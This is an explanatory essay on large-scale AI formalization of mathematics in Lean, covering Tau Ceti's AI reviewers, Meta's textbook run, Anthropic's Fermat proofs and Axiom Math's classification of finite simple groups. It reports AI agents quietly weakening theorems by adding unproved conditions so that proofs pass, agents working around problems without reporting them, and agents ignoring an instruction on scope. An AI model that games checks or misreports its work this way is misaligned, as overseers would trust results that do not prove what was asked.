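Tau Ceti, a Lean library that builds on Mathlib, handles the shortage of reviewers by having AI do the reviewing too. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, support the library. People write roadmaps of what the library should contain, and other people review them. AI agents write all the mathematics, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against rubrics that people have written.

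Tau Ceti's aim is more modest than Mathlib's. The goal is a large library that is correct and good enough to reuse, while making mathematics clear and elegant is left to people. Tau Ceti's developers don't plan to send code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of it.

One of the roadmaps concerns universal covers. A universal cover of a space unwinds all its loops, as an endless line does when wrapped around a circle. Suppose a mathematician proposes an item asking for a definition of universal covers and a proof that any two universal covers of the same space are equivalent. The mathematician may use AI to draft the item, but another person has to review it before it joins the roadmap.

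A volunteer then starts an agent and pays for its use. The agent first looks for existing contributions that need repair or review. If it moves on to new work, it reads a shared list of "intentions", where people register what they are working on, and avoids anything already claimed. It picks the item on universal covers, writes the definition and the proof in Lean, and opens a pull request. Each pull request may add at most 3,000 lines, so Gauss's 60,000 lines would have needed at least 20. If the proof needs a lemma from another unfinished pull request, that pull request must be accepted first.

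After automatic checks of style and documentation, an AI reviewer assesses the work using rubrics that cover correctness, generality, API design, naming, reuse of existing results and several other points. The reviewer is instructed to look for faults, including statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions. For example, suppose the agent defines a universal cover using a condition that no space can meet. Then nothing counts as a universal cover under that definition, any claim about every pair of them is automatically true, and the kernel accepts the proof. A reviewer could expose the problem by asking for one example of a universal cover.

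Each verdict is "block", "changes requested" or "approval". The agent can revise its code or reply to the comments, and then ask for another review. After approval, a server builds the library with the new code and checks every axiom that the proofs use, directly or indirectly. If everything passes, the software merges the contribution.

People have read the roadmap item and the rubrics by this point, but the process doesn't require anyone to read the definition, the theorem or the proof. Only changes to the project's infrastructure, such as the checking software, need human approval, though anyone can read the code and report a problem.

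### Who notices a wrong definition?

This arrangement relies mostly on AI reviewers to catch errors in formal statements. In the sphere-packing project, people wrote the definitions and AI filled in the proofs, so a person could confirm what Gauss had proved with a short check. In Tau Ceti, a person describes the goal in ordinary language and an AI turns it into a formal statement. The writer and reviewer may also be the same model, since volunteers can use Claude or OpenAI's Codex for either job, and two copies of a model could easily misread a roadmap in the same way.

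Tau Ceti's developers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and expect trust to come later, as agents prove more theorems that depend on them. Proving those theorems should expose many mistakes, just as people discover that a lemma in a blueprint is too weak when they try to use it. But a definition that nobody builds on isn't tested this way, and an agent that gets stuck may work around the problem without reporting it. The developers are also working on tools to help people audit long chains of definitions.

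They are also testing the reviewers. In a prototype, human and AI judges compare different reviews of the same contribution to measure which models and rubrics work best. Tau Ceti keeps a public archive of review data for such evaluations. Without these measurements, people would not know how many errors a review was likely to miss.

The rules on intentions also cover the kind of conflict that upset the sphere-packing team. If somebody registers a credible plan to formalize recent research, Tau Ceti will keep those results off its roadmaps. It will not wait for anyone on basic material that graduate students would know, but the developers give student projects extra protection and promise to delete material to make room for them. The developers of a set of Lean test problems follow a similar rule. Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* notes that they left out dimension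 8 because a dedicated project was already formalizing it. These rules are voluntary, so a company testing its agent in private could still ignore registered plans.

### How fast to formalize

Avigad and colleagues think AI could formalize most of mathematics within three years, perhaps sooner, and they do not oppose using it to formalize all of mathematics. They object to large volumes of code that nobody will use. They count the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example, because few people doubted the theorem and the proof runs to 13 million lines. They think a poor formalization is worse than none, because it wastes money and discourages people from doing the job properly.

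Supporters of faster work have several goals. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes a $112.5 million contest to formalize all of mathematics within five years, so that anyone could produce and verify a proof without years of training. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published in November 2026, announced a 16-million-line formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The company presents it as a single reusable library, with each Lean item linked to the passage it comes from. Readers can use these links to compare a formal statement with its source, which addresses one common complaint about AI-written code. Whether the library is reusable will depend on how much other people manage to build on it.

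Other mathematicians mainly want to know whether a result is right. Hales, whose own proof had exhausted its referees, says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to verify his own papers. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a tutorial by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, is explicitly for people with that aim, and treats building a library as a separate task with different advice. A new paper may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, so even ugly code that checks it is useful. Avigad and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say the Lean proof played a key role in convincing people when OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

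The case for quick verification is therefore strong when a result is in doubt, but for a well-established result it depends on whether bad code does lasting harm. If AI can easily produce a better version later, a bad library wastes little more than computing time. The sphere-packing team did start again, and Kevin Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though an AI had finished first in both cases. But both projects already had committed leaders. An announcement that the work is done may much more easily discourage a student choosing a thesis topic or a funder deciding what to support.

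## Fermat's Last Theorem: coordinating dozens, then a thousand, AI agents

In Tau Ceti, people plan the library and AI agents write it. Researchers at Meta left more of the planning to their agents. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 agents formalized a 500-page graduate textbook in a week, writing 130,000 lines of Lean in one shared code base. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had dozens of agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and in November 1,000 agents formalized it again in a little over a day.

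All three runs ended with proofs that Lean accepted. Most of the trouble came from coordination. Agents defined the same object twice, waited for one another's unfinished work or lost track of which work was already done.

### A textbook in a week

Meta's researchers first had one agent write all the statements and launch a separate agent to prove each one. This worked for a short paper, but the agent in charge could not keep track of anything much longer. The researchers then copied how human software teams work.

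For each chapter, a "sketcher" agent wrote the definitions and statements in Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proofs. Each "prover" agent took a theorem to prove. A prover that found a problem with a statement could fix it or report an issue, a short text file in a shared folder. "Maintainer" agents worked through the issues. A few other agents looked for duplicated code, closed old issues and tracked progress towards 340 target theorems and definitions, which an AI model had picked out of the book.

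Two reviewer agents checked every change. One compared the statements with the textbook, and the other checked code quality. A change joined the shared code only if both approved it and the whole project still compiled. Reviewers made up almost half of the 30,000 agents but used about 6% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The researchers checked some key statements themselves and accept that others may not match the textbook.

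The agents proved all 340 targets, but they had serious problems with definitions. Three of them separately defined an N-partition, which is a list of N non-negative whole numbers in non-increasing order. When agents noticed, they wrote a shared definition, and two chapters switched to it. The third chapter already had 8,000 lines built on its own definition, so an agent proved that the two definitions were equivalent and kept both.

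The Bender–Knuth involution caused more trouble. It acts on tableaux, which are arrangements of numbers that never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. For the numbers 1 and 2, it swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s. In a tableau with 1, 1 in the top row and a single 2 below the first 1, changing every 1 to a 2 and every 2 to a 1 would put a 2 above a 1, which breaks the column rule. The involution therefore leaves a 1 alone if there is a 2 directly below it, so the result has 1, 2 in the top row and 2 below the 1.

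Two agents defined this map, and both got it wrong. One ignored the pairs in columns, and the other allowed for them but changed the wrong entries in a row. Provers then proved whichever lemmas were true of the faulty definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments, reported issues and even gave counterexamples, but none of them investigated the underlying problem or found a clear way to fix it. The reviewers may have made this worse by resisting changes to code that already worked.

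In a blueprint project, someone who gets stuck on a false lemma can ask the lead. Meta's agents also got stuck, but none saw enough of the project to act on the evidence. A few times, the researchers paused the run and had separate agents write detailed reports on what was blocking the remaining targets. The researchers say they deliberately did not study the mathematics themselves, and only asked for more detail and decided which findings to pursue first.

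Strict and loose rules caused different problems. When the researchers required agents to document exactly what was blocking them, some turned into "LLM bureaucrats" that explained why a distant issue prevented any progress. With looser rules, agents showed more initiative but duplicated more code. Some also ignored an instruction not to prove results that the book only cites and, for example, began developing a whole theory to prove a formula for counting domino tilings.

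The system also had no dependency graph. Agents often wrote down which tasks depended on which others, but the software did not use these notes and relaunched agents whose tasks were blocked. More than 4,600 agents stopped for this reason without submitting anything. The system merged changes into the shared code one at a time, so a change might no longer fit by the time it reached the front of the queue. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $100,000, and that fixing faults like these could make it three to ten times cheaper with the same model.

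### Prove2Me: a separate file for every statement

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success, then quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. Only about 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, came from these attempts.

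The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had designed with colleagues at Columbia. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that each theorem has a "card" with its formal statement, the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can edit the statement once it is on the platform. Proofs go in separate files, and the platform accepts one only if it proves exactly the statement on the card. An agent that thinks a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation.

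A proof can use cards that nobody has proved yet. In the earlier example about primes, Ana could submit her proof of the theorem as soon as Lemmas 3 and 4 had cards. The platform would list both lemmas as open tasks and mark the theorem as proved once others had proved them. This is much like a blueprint, except that the arrows come from the proofs and any agent can split a statement into smaller ones.

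Anthropic credits the platform with three improvements:

- Agents could look at the graph of statements to see what had been proved and what to attempt next, so they did not have to remember the state of the project.
- Lean compiled much less code. In an ordinary project, changing one proof can force Lean to recompile every file that depends on it. On Prove2Me, other proofs depend only on the statement, which never changes.
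- Agents could search the descriptions for an existing theorem before trying to prove it again.

The platform also gives agents a clear way to report a false statement. In a project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about graphs, one agent's proof relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent saw the disproof and wrote a new card with the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. Meta's agents had also found counterexamples, but they recorded them in file comments, which are much easier to overlook than a card marked false.

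The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that only the platform changed between failure and success. This goes further than Anthropic's account, which also mentions a new harness (the software that runs the agents) and doesn't describe a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own results. Their six agents, running on two consumer subscriptions costing about $400, used Prove2Me to write 151,000 lines formalizing a different textbook. That is more code than Meta's agents wrote, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but Chen and colleagues also used newer models and say they cannot separate the models' effect from the platform's.

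### Who checked the statements?

On Prove2Me, a person normally checks the main statements before agents start proving them. Whoever proposes a project has to confirm the goal, the definitions it depends on and the main intermediate lemmas one at a time. To help people who cannot read Lean, an agent that has not seen the original source translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics. In one project, the translation showed that the Lean statement did not require two sets to be complementary, although they were supposed to be. The person then has to decide whether the difference matters.

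Chen and colleagues give a good reason for keeping people involved. They cite an audit of AI-written formalizations in which only about 43% of the proved statements matched their intended meaning.

The Fermat run relied much less on people. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem, and agents wrote and checked all the others. This was reasonable because the final theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. If an agent defined some intermediate object badly, the proof might fail or take a longer route, but a completed proof would still establish Fermat's Last Theorem. The same arrangement would be much riskier for the Hodge conjecture, whose statement needs new definitions.

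### Eleven days in August

The run started on 7 August. It followed a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, which starts by assuming that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A counterexample would produce an unusual elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Results by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply the existence of a particularly simple type of modular form, but no such form exists.

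Dozens of agents worked on different parts of this argument at once. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They finished with about 30,300, of which the final theorem used 29,511. The proof was 13 million lines long, and the agents wrote about six billion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Meta's had.

Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional short instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the literature had already divided the proof into its main theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the opening step follows the blueprint of Kevin Buzzard's human-led project at Imperial College London. The agents also adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier human formalization, which had proved the theorem for many smaller exponents. The claim that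 Claude worked "largely autonomously" is fair for the eleven days, but people had already worked out what to prove and roughly in what order.

The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening. On day 10, an agent took a little over two hours to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks. They also underestimated some work. One agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, but another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months. A person who used these estimates to set priorities could easily have sent agents to the wrong part of the proof.

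### Agents checking agents

Before working on a statement, agents usually asked others to check that it was true. This caught several false statements, including one on day 9. Agents corrected it and finished the whole branch less than three hours later.

The checks were not always reliable. On the morning of day 11, an agent reported having approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about in general terms. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent discovered a similar mistake in its own review. It had assumed that if multiplying two maps by the same number r gives the same result, the maps must be equal. This reasoning works for ordinary numbers when r is not zero, but it can fail for the geometric objects in the lemma, just as it fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 3 and doubling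 9 both give 6. The agent found its mistake only because another agent had objected to the lemma.

All these agents ran the same model, so it is encouraging that one could find an error another had missed. However, Claude itself chose most of the examples that Anthropic published, and they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. A missed error also mattered less here than it would in Tau Ceti. Because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma, the reviews mainly saved effort.

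### When the platform said "Proved"

At 10:01 pm on 17 August, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. When a team member asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent advised them to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The distinction was important because the platform checks one card at a time. It confirms that a theorem follows from the cards its proof uses, and separately that each of those cards has a proof. It can therefore miss mistakes in how the cards fit together. Suppose the proof of card A uses card B, and the proof of card B uses card A. Each proof is valid if the other card is true, but the two proofs together establish neither card. The team therefore had to confirm both that every proof compiled and that the graph contained no cycles.

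The next morning they recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later they built the whole proof as one Lean project, which confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry". They then ran comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement, and nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel. Both accepted the result.

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled the code himself and ran comparator on it. Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as it does for Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. According to The Next Web, he also looked for signs of cheating by asking an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned about 100 lines. Buzzard read them, and they defined a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. This was a sensible way to search 13 million lines, though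 it depended on the agent not missing anything.

A few days later, the security company Trail of Bits showed why such checks are necessary. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), it describes a bug that made Lean's editor put its blue ticks beside a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug was not in the kernel, and it did not affect Anthropic's result, which several tools had checked without relying on the ticks.

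### What the intermediate theorems say

The final statement was right. To check whether the agents had also proved the famous theorems along the way, Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the code with the original papers. One AI agent listed the differences, and a second tried to find mistakes in the list.

Asher found no mathematical errors, but many of the intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions. For example, in the 1995 account, an elliptic curve is modular if it meets any of several equivalent conditions, such as the existence of a certain kind of map onto the curve. The Lean definition compares two lists of numbers, one from a modular form and one from counting points on the curve. Asher found no proof in the code connecting the two definitions. Other results apply only to Frey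 curves.

This does not weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would mislead someone who took a theorem labelled "Ribet" from the code and assumed it was Ribet's general result. Anthropic warns against this assumption in its documentation.

The code also contains a lot of duplication. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof two weeks later, Claude found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Agents could search the cards, but about 533,000 smaller lemmas in the proof files had no cards. Keeping every proof separate let agents work without getting in one another's way, but it also meant they kept proving the same small facts. The duplication makes the code even harder to reuse than Gauss's sphere-packing proof.

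### A thousand agents in November

In November Anthropic published a second run, this time without Prove2Me or instructions from a researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls it a "toy experiment". One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They wrote a third as many tokens as the August agents, and their proof was a seventh as long.

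Each agent had its own virtual machine. In earlier runs, about 100 agents shared one machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents worked in isolated environments, and automated systems monitored what they did.

The lead's instructions were to split the problem into parts and assign them to helpers. Helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. They stored their Lean files in a shared Git repository, where a grader checked each finished proof. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished. Such a database can handle many agents writing at once, which can prevent two agents from getting the same task when they claim it at the same moment. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging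 it to continue.

| | Meta's textbook | Fermat, August | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 30,000 in total | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared record | Issue files and Git | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Database and Git |
| Statements people supplied | None; agents took them from the book | The final theorem | 60, including the final theorem |
| Time | 1 week | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
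| Tokens written | 0.56 billion | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 130,000 | 13 million | Just under 2 million |

Martin writes that the agents received no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organize themselves, but they had already received a great deal. Besides the final theorem, their list included 59 intermediate statements, each with a one-line description. They also had all the definitions these statements used, a one-sentence outline of the argument and 47 lemmas that the August agents had proved.

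The 59 statements were probably the most valuable part. Writing good intermediate statements is a large part of the work in any blueprint project. The August agents had to write them as they went along, and they made mistakes. The November agents started with statements that had a good chance of fitting together, because a complete proof already existed. An agent that lost track of everything else could also compare the list with the repository to see which main results were still missing.

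The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 agents could divide up the work between the given statements and combine their results without a specialized platform, but not that they can organize a large proof from scratch. The result is still impressive, because dozens of agents had failed to stay coordinated a few months earlier. A newer model, the database, the larger team and the material from August may each explain part of the improvement, but Anthropic changed them all together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The savings in time and tokens are hard to interpret for the same reason.

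A more informative test would give the same 1,000 agents only the final theorem, or give the 60 statements to a team using Prove2Me. Choosing a theorem that nobody has formalized would be even better, since the August proof had already shown that the whole plan could work.

### Buzzard's project continues

Buzzard's project has a different aim, which he described in his talk *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) as teaching Lean a modern proof of the theorem. It has £1 million of public funding for the five years to September 2029. Buzzard promised only that, by then, the project would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results already known in the 1980s. The project assumes those results for now and concentrates on the newer mathematics. Anthropic's agents proved everything, but they followed the older argument and often proved only the special cases they needed.

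The work is also divided differently. Taylor planned most of the route, and the blueprint for the first phase alone is 86 pages long. Contributors submit their work in separate changes, and a person reviews each one. When a piece is general enough to be useful elsewhere, the project moves it into Mathlib. This is far slower than letting agents add thousands of cards a day, but people understand each part before the next one relies on it.

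Buzzard nearly missed Anthropic's email about the result because he was at a music festival with poor reception and assumed the unfamiliar sender was a crank. He later congratulated the company, but wrote on Xena that the result "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because he had already been 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was correct. He was much more excited about what agents might check next. Some papers in his field rely on results that are supposedly "known to the experts", and formalizing those papers would show exactly what they assume.

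He also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web estimates the cost at $300,000, based on the public price of a similar model for the six billion tokens the agents wrote. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the text the agents read. In Meta's run, writing accounted for only about $14,000 of the estimated $100,000 cost. If the proportions were similar, the Fermat run would have cost around $2 million at public prices, although Anthropic's own costs would be lower.

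Buzzard still has most of his project to complete. He promised his funders that he would add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will create such a document. The company did publish a written guide to its own proof, but it removed the agents' comments from the code before release because the comments mixed mathematics with notes about managing the work. Anyone who wants to know why an agent chose a particular step has to work it out from the Lean code.

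## The classification of finite simple groups: a human division of labour audited by machines

Anthropic's agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that number theorists had studied closely for thirty years. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, was the work of about 100 mathematicians and ran to some 15,000 pages, far more than one person could check. Experts believed the result largely because they trusted one another. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a formal proof in Lean. Its agents confirmed the theorem but also found a false step in a 1986 paper on a central part of the argument.

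### What the theorem lists

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives another member, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into smaller ones much as whole numbers break down into primes. The cube's group breaks down into one group of three elements and three groups of two, and 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24. Mathematicians call a group simple if it does not break down any further.

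The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of four kinds, which Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) compares to a periodic table:

| Kind | How many | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic groups of prime size | One for each prime | The 5 rotations of a regular pentagon |
| Alternating groups | One for each number of objects from 5 up | The 60 rotations of an icosahedron |
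| Groups of Lie type | 16 infinite families | PSL₂(7), a group of matrices with 168 elements |
| Sporadic groups | Exactly 26 | The Monster, with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements |

Most of the difficulty lies in proving that the list of groups is complete. Ronald Solomon, who worked on the original proof, points out in Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015) that chemists never try to prove they have found every element. He adds that "a lot of us will be somewhat embarrassed" if someone discovers a new finite simple group next year.

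### Gorenstein's plan

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an involution, an element that undoes itself when repeated, like a half-turn. The elements that commute with an involution form its centralizer, and only finitely many simple groups can share a given centralizer. Mathematicians could therefore start from a possible centralizer and work out which simple groups might contain it. Zvonimir Janko did this in 1965 and found a group with 175,560 elements, the first new sporadic group in nearly a century.

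More discoveries followed, so for years nobody could state the theorem exactly. There was also no overall strategy until Daniel Gorenstein presented one in Chicago in June 1972. The historian Remmert and the group theorist Waldecker describe it in *Big mathematics*. Gorenstein supposed that some simple group was missing from the list and considered the smallest such group. Any smaller simple group involved in its structure must then be on the list, which limits what the missing group can look like. He divided the remaining possibilities into cases and explained, for each, whether published papers already covered it, whether he had an idea for it, and where he expected trouble.

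Much like a blueprint with a status for each node, this let a young mathematician pick up one case without mastering the rest. Colleagues later recalled thinking the plan was good but completely unrealistic, yet in June 1976 one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote to Feit that he felt "the ball game is over".

Gorenstein assigned tasks and tracked progress, and colleagues called him the project's CEO or godfather. Remmert and Waldecker are still looking for documents that show how he and others divided the work, so the record of what had been done may have existed largely in his head and in conversations at conferences. Referees and readers could check individual papers, at least in principle. But the papers together also had to cover every case, and very few people could judge whether they did.

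### The missing case

Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the proof still lacked the quasithin case. This case concerns groups where odd primes play only a small part in the subgroups that mathematicians use to study the prime 2. Geoffrey Mason had dealt with part of it in an unpublished manuscript, and the rest turned out to be deep and difficult. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system for formalizing this literature, notes that Harada and Solomon later filled in another omitted case.

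The philosopher John Hardwig's work on trust helps explain what went wrong. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he argued that people can reasonably believe something without having the evidence themselves if they have good reason to think someone else has it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he added that the other person must be honest, competent, careful and a good judge of the limits of their own knowledge. Under these conditions, people can reasonably accept the proof without reading every paper in it, which nobody could have done.

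The group theorists were honest and extremely competent, and they had good reason to trust one another's published results, but the quasithin case had no complete proof. As the news passed from the people working on it to Gorenstein, and from him to everyone else, "someone is dealing with this case" seems to have become "this case is done". Most mathematicians outside the field had only the announcement to go on. A public table like Polymath8's would probably have shown a question mark beside the quasithin case for twenty years.

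Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and later Solomon set out to rewrite the proof in one place. In 2015 Solomon expected this second-generation proof to fill ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. It reduces the number of authors a reader has to trust, but it is still far too long for most users of the theorem to check.

### Twenty-four days

Axiom Math's staff opened a Slack channel for their formalization on 1 October 2026. They began by turning the first-generation proof into a blueprint with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The first agents started claiming tasks on GitHub the next day, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Some agents broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or combined code. An agent that needed an unproved theorem could pass it to another agent. Mathematicians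 dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

The agents soon began to make theorems easier in a way that Lean could not detect. When they could not prove a theorem, they sometimes added an unproved condition to it and proved the weaker result. Suppose the task is to show that every group of some kind contains an involution, and an agent proves that every such group *with an even number of elements* contains one. The proof is valid, but the agent has skipped the hard part. The command that prints axioms would not reveal this, because a condition written into a theorem is not an axiom. The staff had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such assumptions. Prove2Me prevents this by fixing each statement before anyone proves it.

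By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster exists and is simple. Three days later progress almost stopped. Dozens of agents were still writing code, but they completed only one milestone in a day. Each remaining task hid many smaller unsolved problems, so an agent could keep proving lemmas without knowing how much was left. The staff divided these tasks further and required agents to explain how the smaller results would combine to give the one they needed. Meta's agents had needed a similar intervention when researchers paused their run to find out what was blocking it.

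Compiling the code also became a bottleneck, so engineers built a shared store of results that Lean had already checked.

The finished proof has 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's standard axioms. On the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors and list 139 source works for the first blueprint, but 715 papers and books for the finished project. Planning therefore seems to have identified only part of the literature that the proof needed.

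### Thirty-four deviations

Translating the proof into Lean exposed many faults in the published papers. Axiom describes most of them as minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" that it had to resolve. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, calls all 34 major logical errors. That is probably too strong, since 机器之心 reports that they range from slips and missing conditions to arguments that the team had to rework.

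One error came from the book in which Aschbacher and Smith closed the quasithin gap. They stated in a lemma that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a counterexample using SL₂(5), a group of 120 matrices, for which one quantity is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument relied on equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

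This example shows why the number of errors is a poor measure of how serious they are. If nothing else had depended on the equation, correcting it would have meant changing one symbol. An expert reading only the lemma could not have known whether the error was that minor.

### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians identify a group from its involutions. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines what makes a group unbalanced. For any group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A group can be broken down along its normal subgroups.) The centralizer C of an involution t in G is also a group, so it has its own subgroup O(C). G is unbalanced if, for some t, O(C) does not lie inside O(G).

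For example, let G be the group of even rearrangements of seven objects, which are those made up of an even number of swaps. G is simple, so O(G) contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing. Let t swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4. Rotations of objects 5, 6 and 7 commute with t because they act on different objects. These rotations form a normal subgroup of the centralizer of t with three elements, an odd number. This subgroup is not contained in O(G), so G is unbalanced.

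Axiom Math followed a proof that John Walter published in 1986, three years after Gorenstein's announcement. At one point Walter starts with a group from a certain family and assumes that the simple groups inside the centralizers of involutions always belong to the same family. The agents disproved this with a counterexample that starts from PSL₂(49).

PSL₂(49) consists of two-by-two matrices whose entries come from a number system with 49 elements. These elements have the form a + bi, where a and b are remainders from 0 to 6 on division by 7, and i² = −1. Replacing every a + bi by a − bi maps the group to itself, and doing so twice changes nothing, so this replacement is an involution in a slightly larger group that contains PSL₂(49). The matrices it leaves unchanged include those whose entries are ordinary remainders, which form PSL₂(7), the simple group inside the centralizer. Walter's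 family includes PSL₂(49) but excludes PSL₂(7), because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of 2, so the argument leads outside the family.

This broke Walter's proof but did not make the theorem false. 虎嗅网 writes that the whole 15,000-page structure was in danger of collapsing, but also that the team could have borrowed a proof from the second-generation project. The team decided against it because it would have brought in many new dependencies.

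Instead they consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory Solomon proposed in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents used it to prove a new result called "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which the same simple group survives when one compares certain subgroups. Combined with existing results, this was enough to prove the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. Afterwards, Axiom Math's mathematicians found a shorter route that used only first-generation methods and did not need the new result. They still included the result, with a full proof, in a 35-page paper.

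虎嗅网 presents the episode as the first time AI acted as a research partner in mathematics at this level. The agents found the error and wrote the new proof, but the idea that led to the repair came from an expert who had worked on the classification fifty years earlier. The agents' best contribution was probably the counterexample, because it shows exactly which claim is false and an expert can check it quickly without trusting the agents. A report that Walter's proof "could not be formalized" would have been much less useful, because Lyons and Solomon would have had to find out whether the fault was in the paper or in the agents.

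Walter's error is also harder than the quasithin gap to blame on poor communication. The proof was complete and published, and its author was an expert, so readers had good reasons, by Hardwig's standards, to trust it. The theorem was true even though the proof was wrong, and for forty years using the theorem gave them no reason to recheck the proof.

### When a person should decide

Between January and August 2026, the FormaTheoria system formalized four major theorems from the classification, including Feit and Thompson's. People gave it three books to start from, and it followed references to find twelve more sources that it needed. About 1.2 million lines of the finished code came from an earlier project at Tsinghua University.

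FormaTheoria's agents translate each definition or theorem into Lean, and other agents compare the translation with the source before approving it. After approval, the statement is normally fixed, although agents may replace its proof. If an approved statement conflicts with later material, a special agent can repair it, but only if the sources support the change, and all other work stops during the repair. When the agents cannot find a translation, proof or repair that the sources support, the system passes the problem to a person.

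Nie and colleagues report two cases that reached people because the sources contained errors. In one, the agents repeatedly failed to prove a proposition about the subgroups in Feit and Thompson's proof. People read the argument and found that a definition in the book had an M instead of an H, a misprint that also appeared in another book. In the other case, the agents found counterexamples to a textbook's list of the possible subgroups of certain matrix groups. The printed version had a divisor in the wrong condition, so the list left out, for instance, a six-element subgroup of PSL₂(9).

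An agent free to change the definition might have fixed the misprint sooner. It might also have changed a correct definition because it could not find a proof, and Lean would have accepted either change. Sending these cases to people was therefore sensible, and two cases in about seven months is a small burden.

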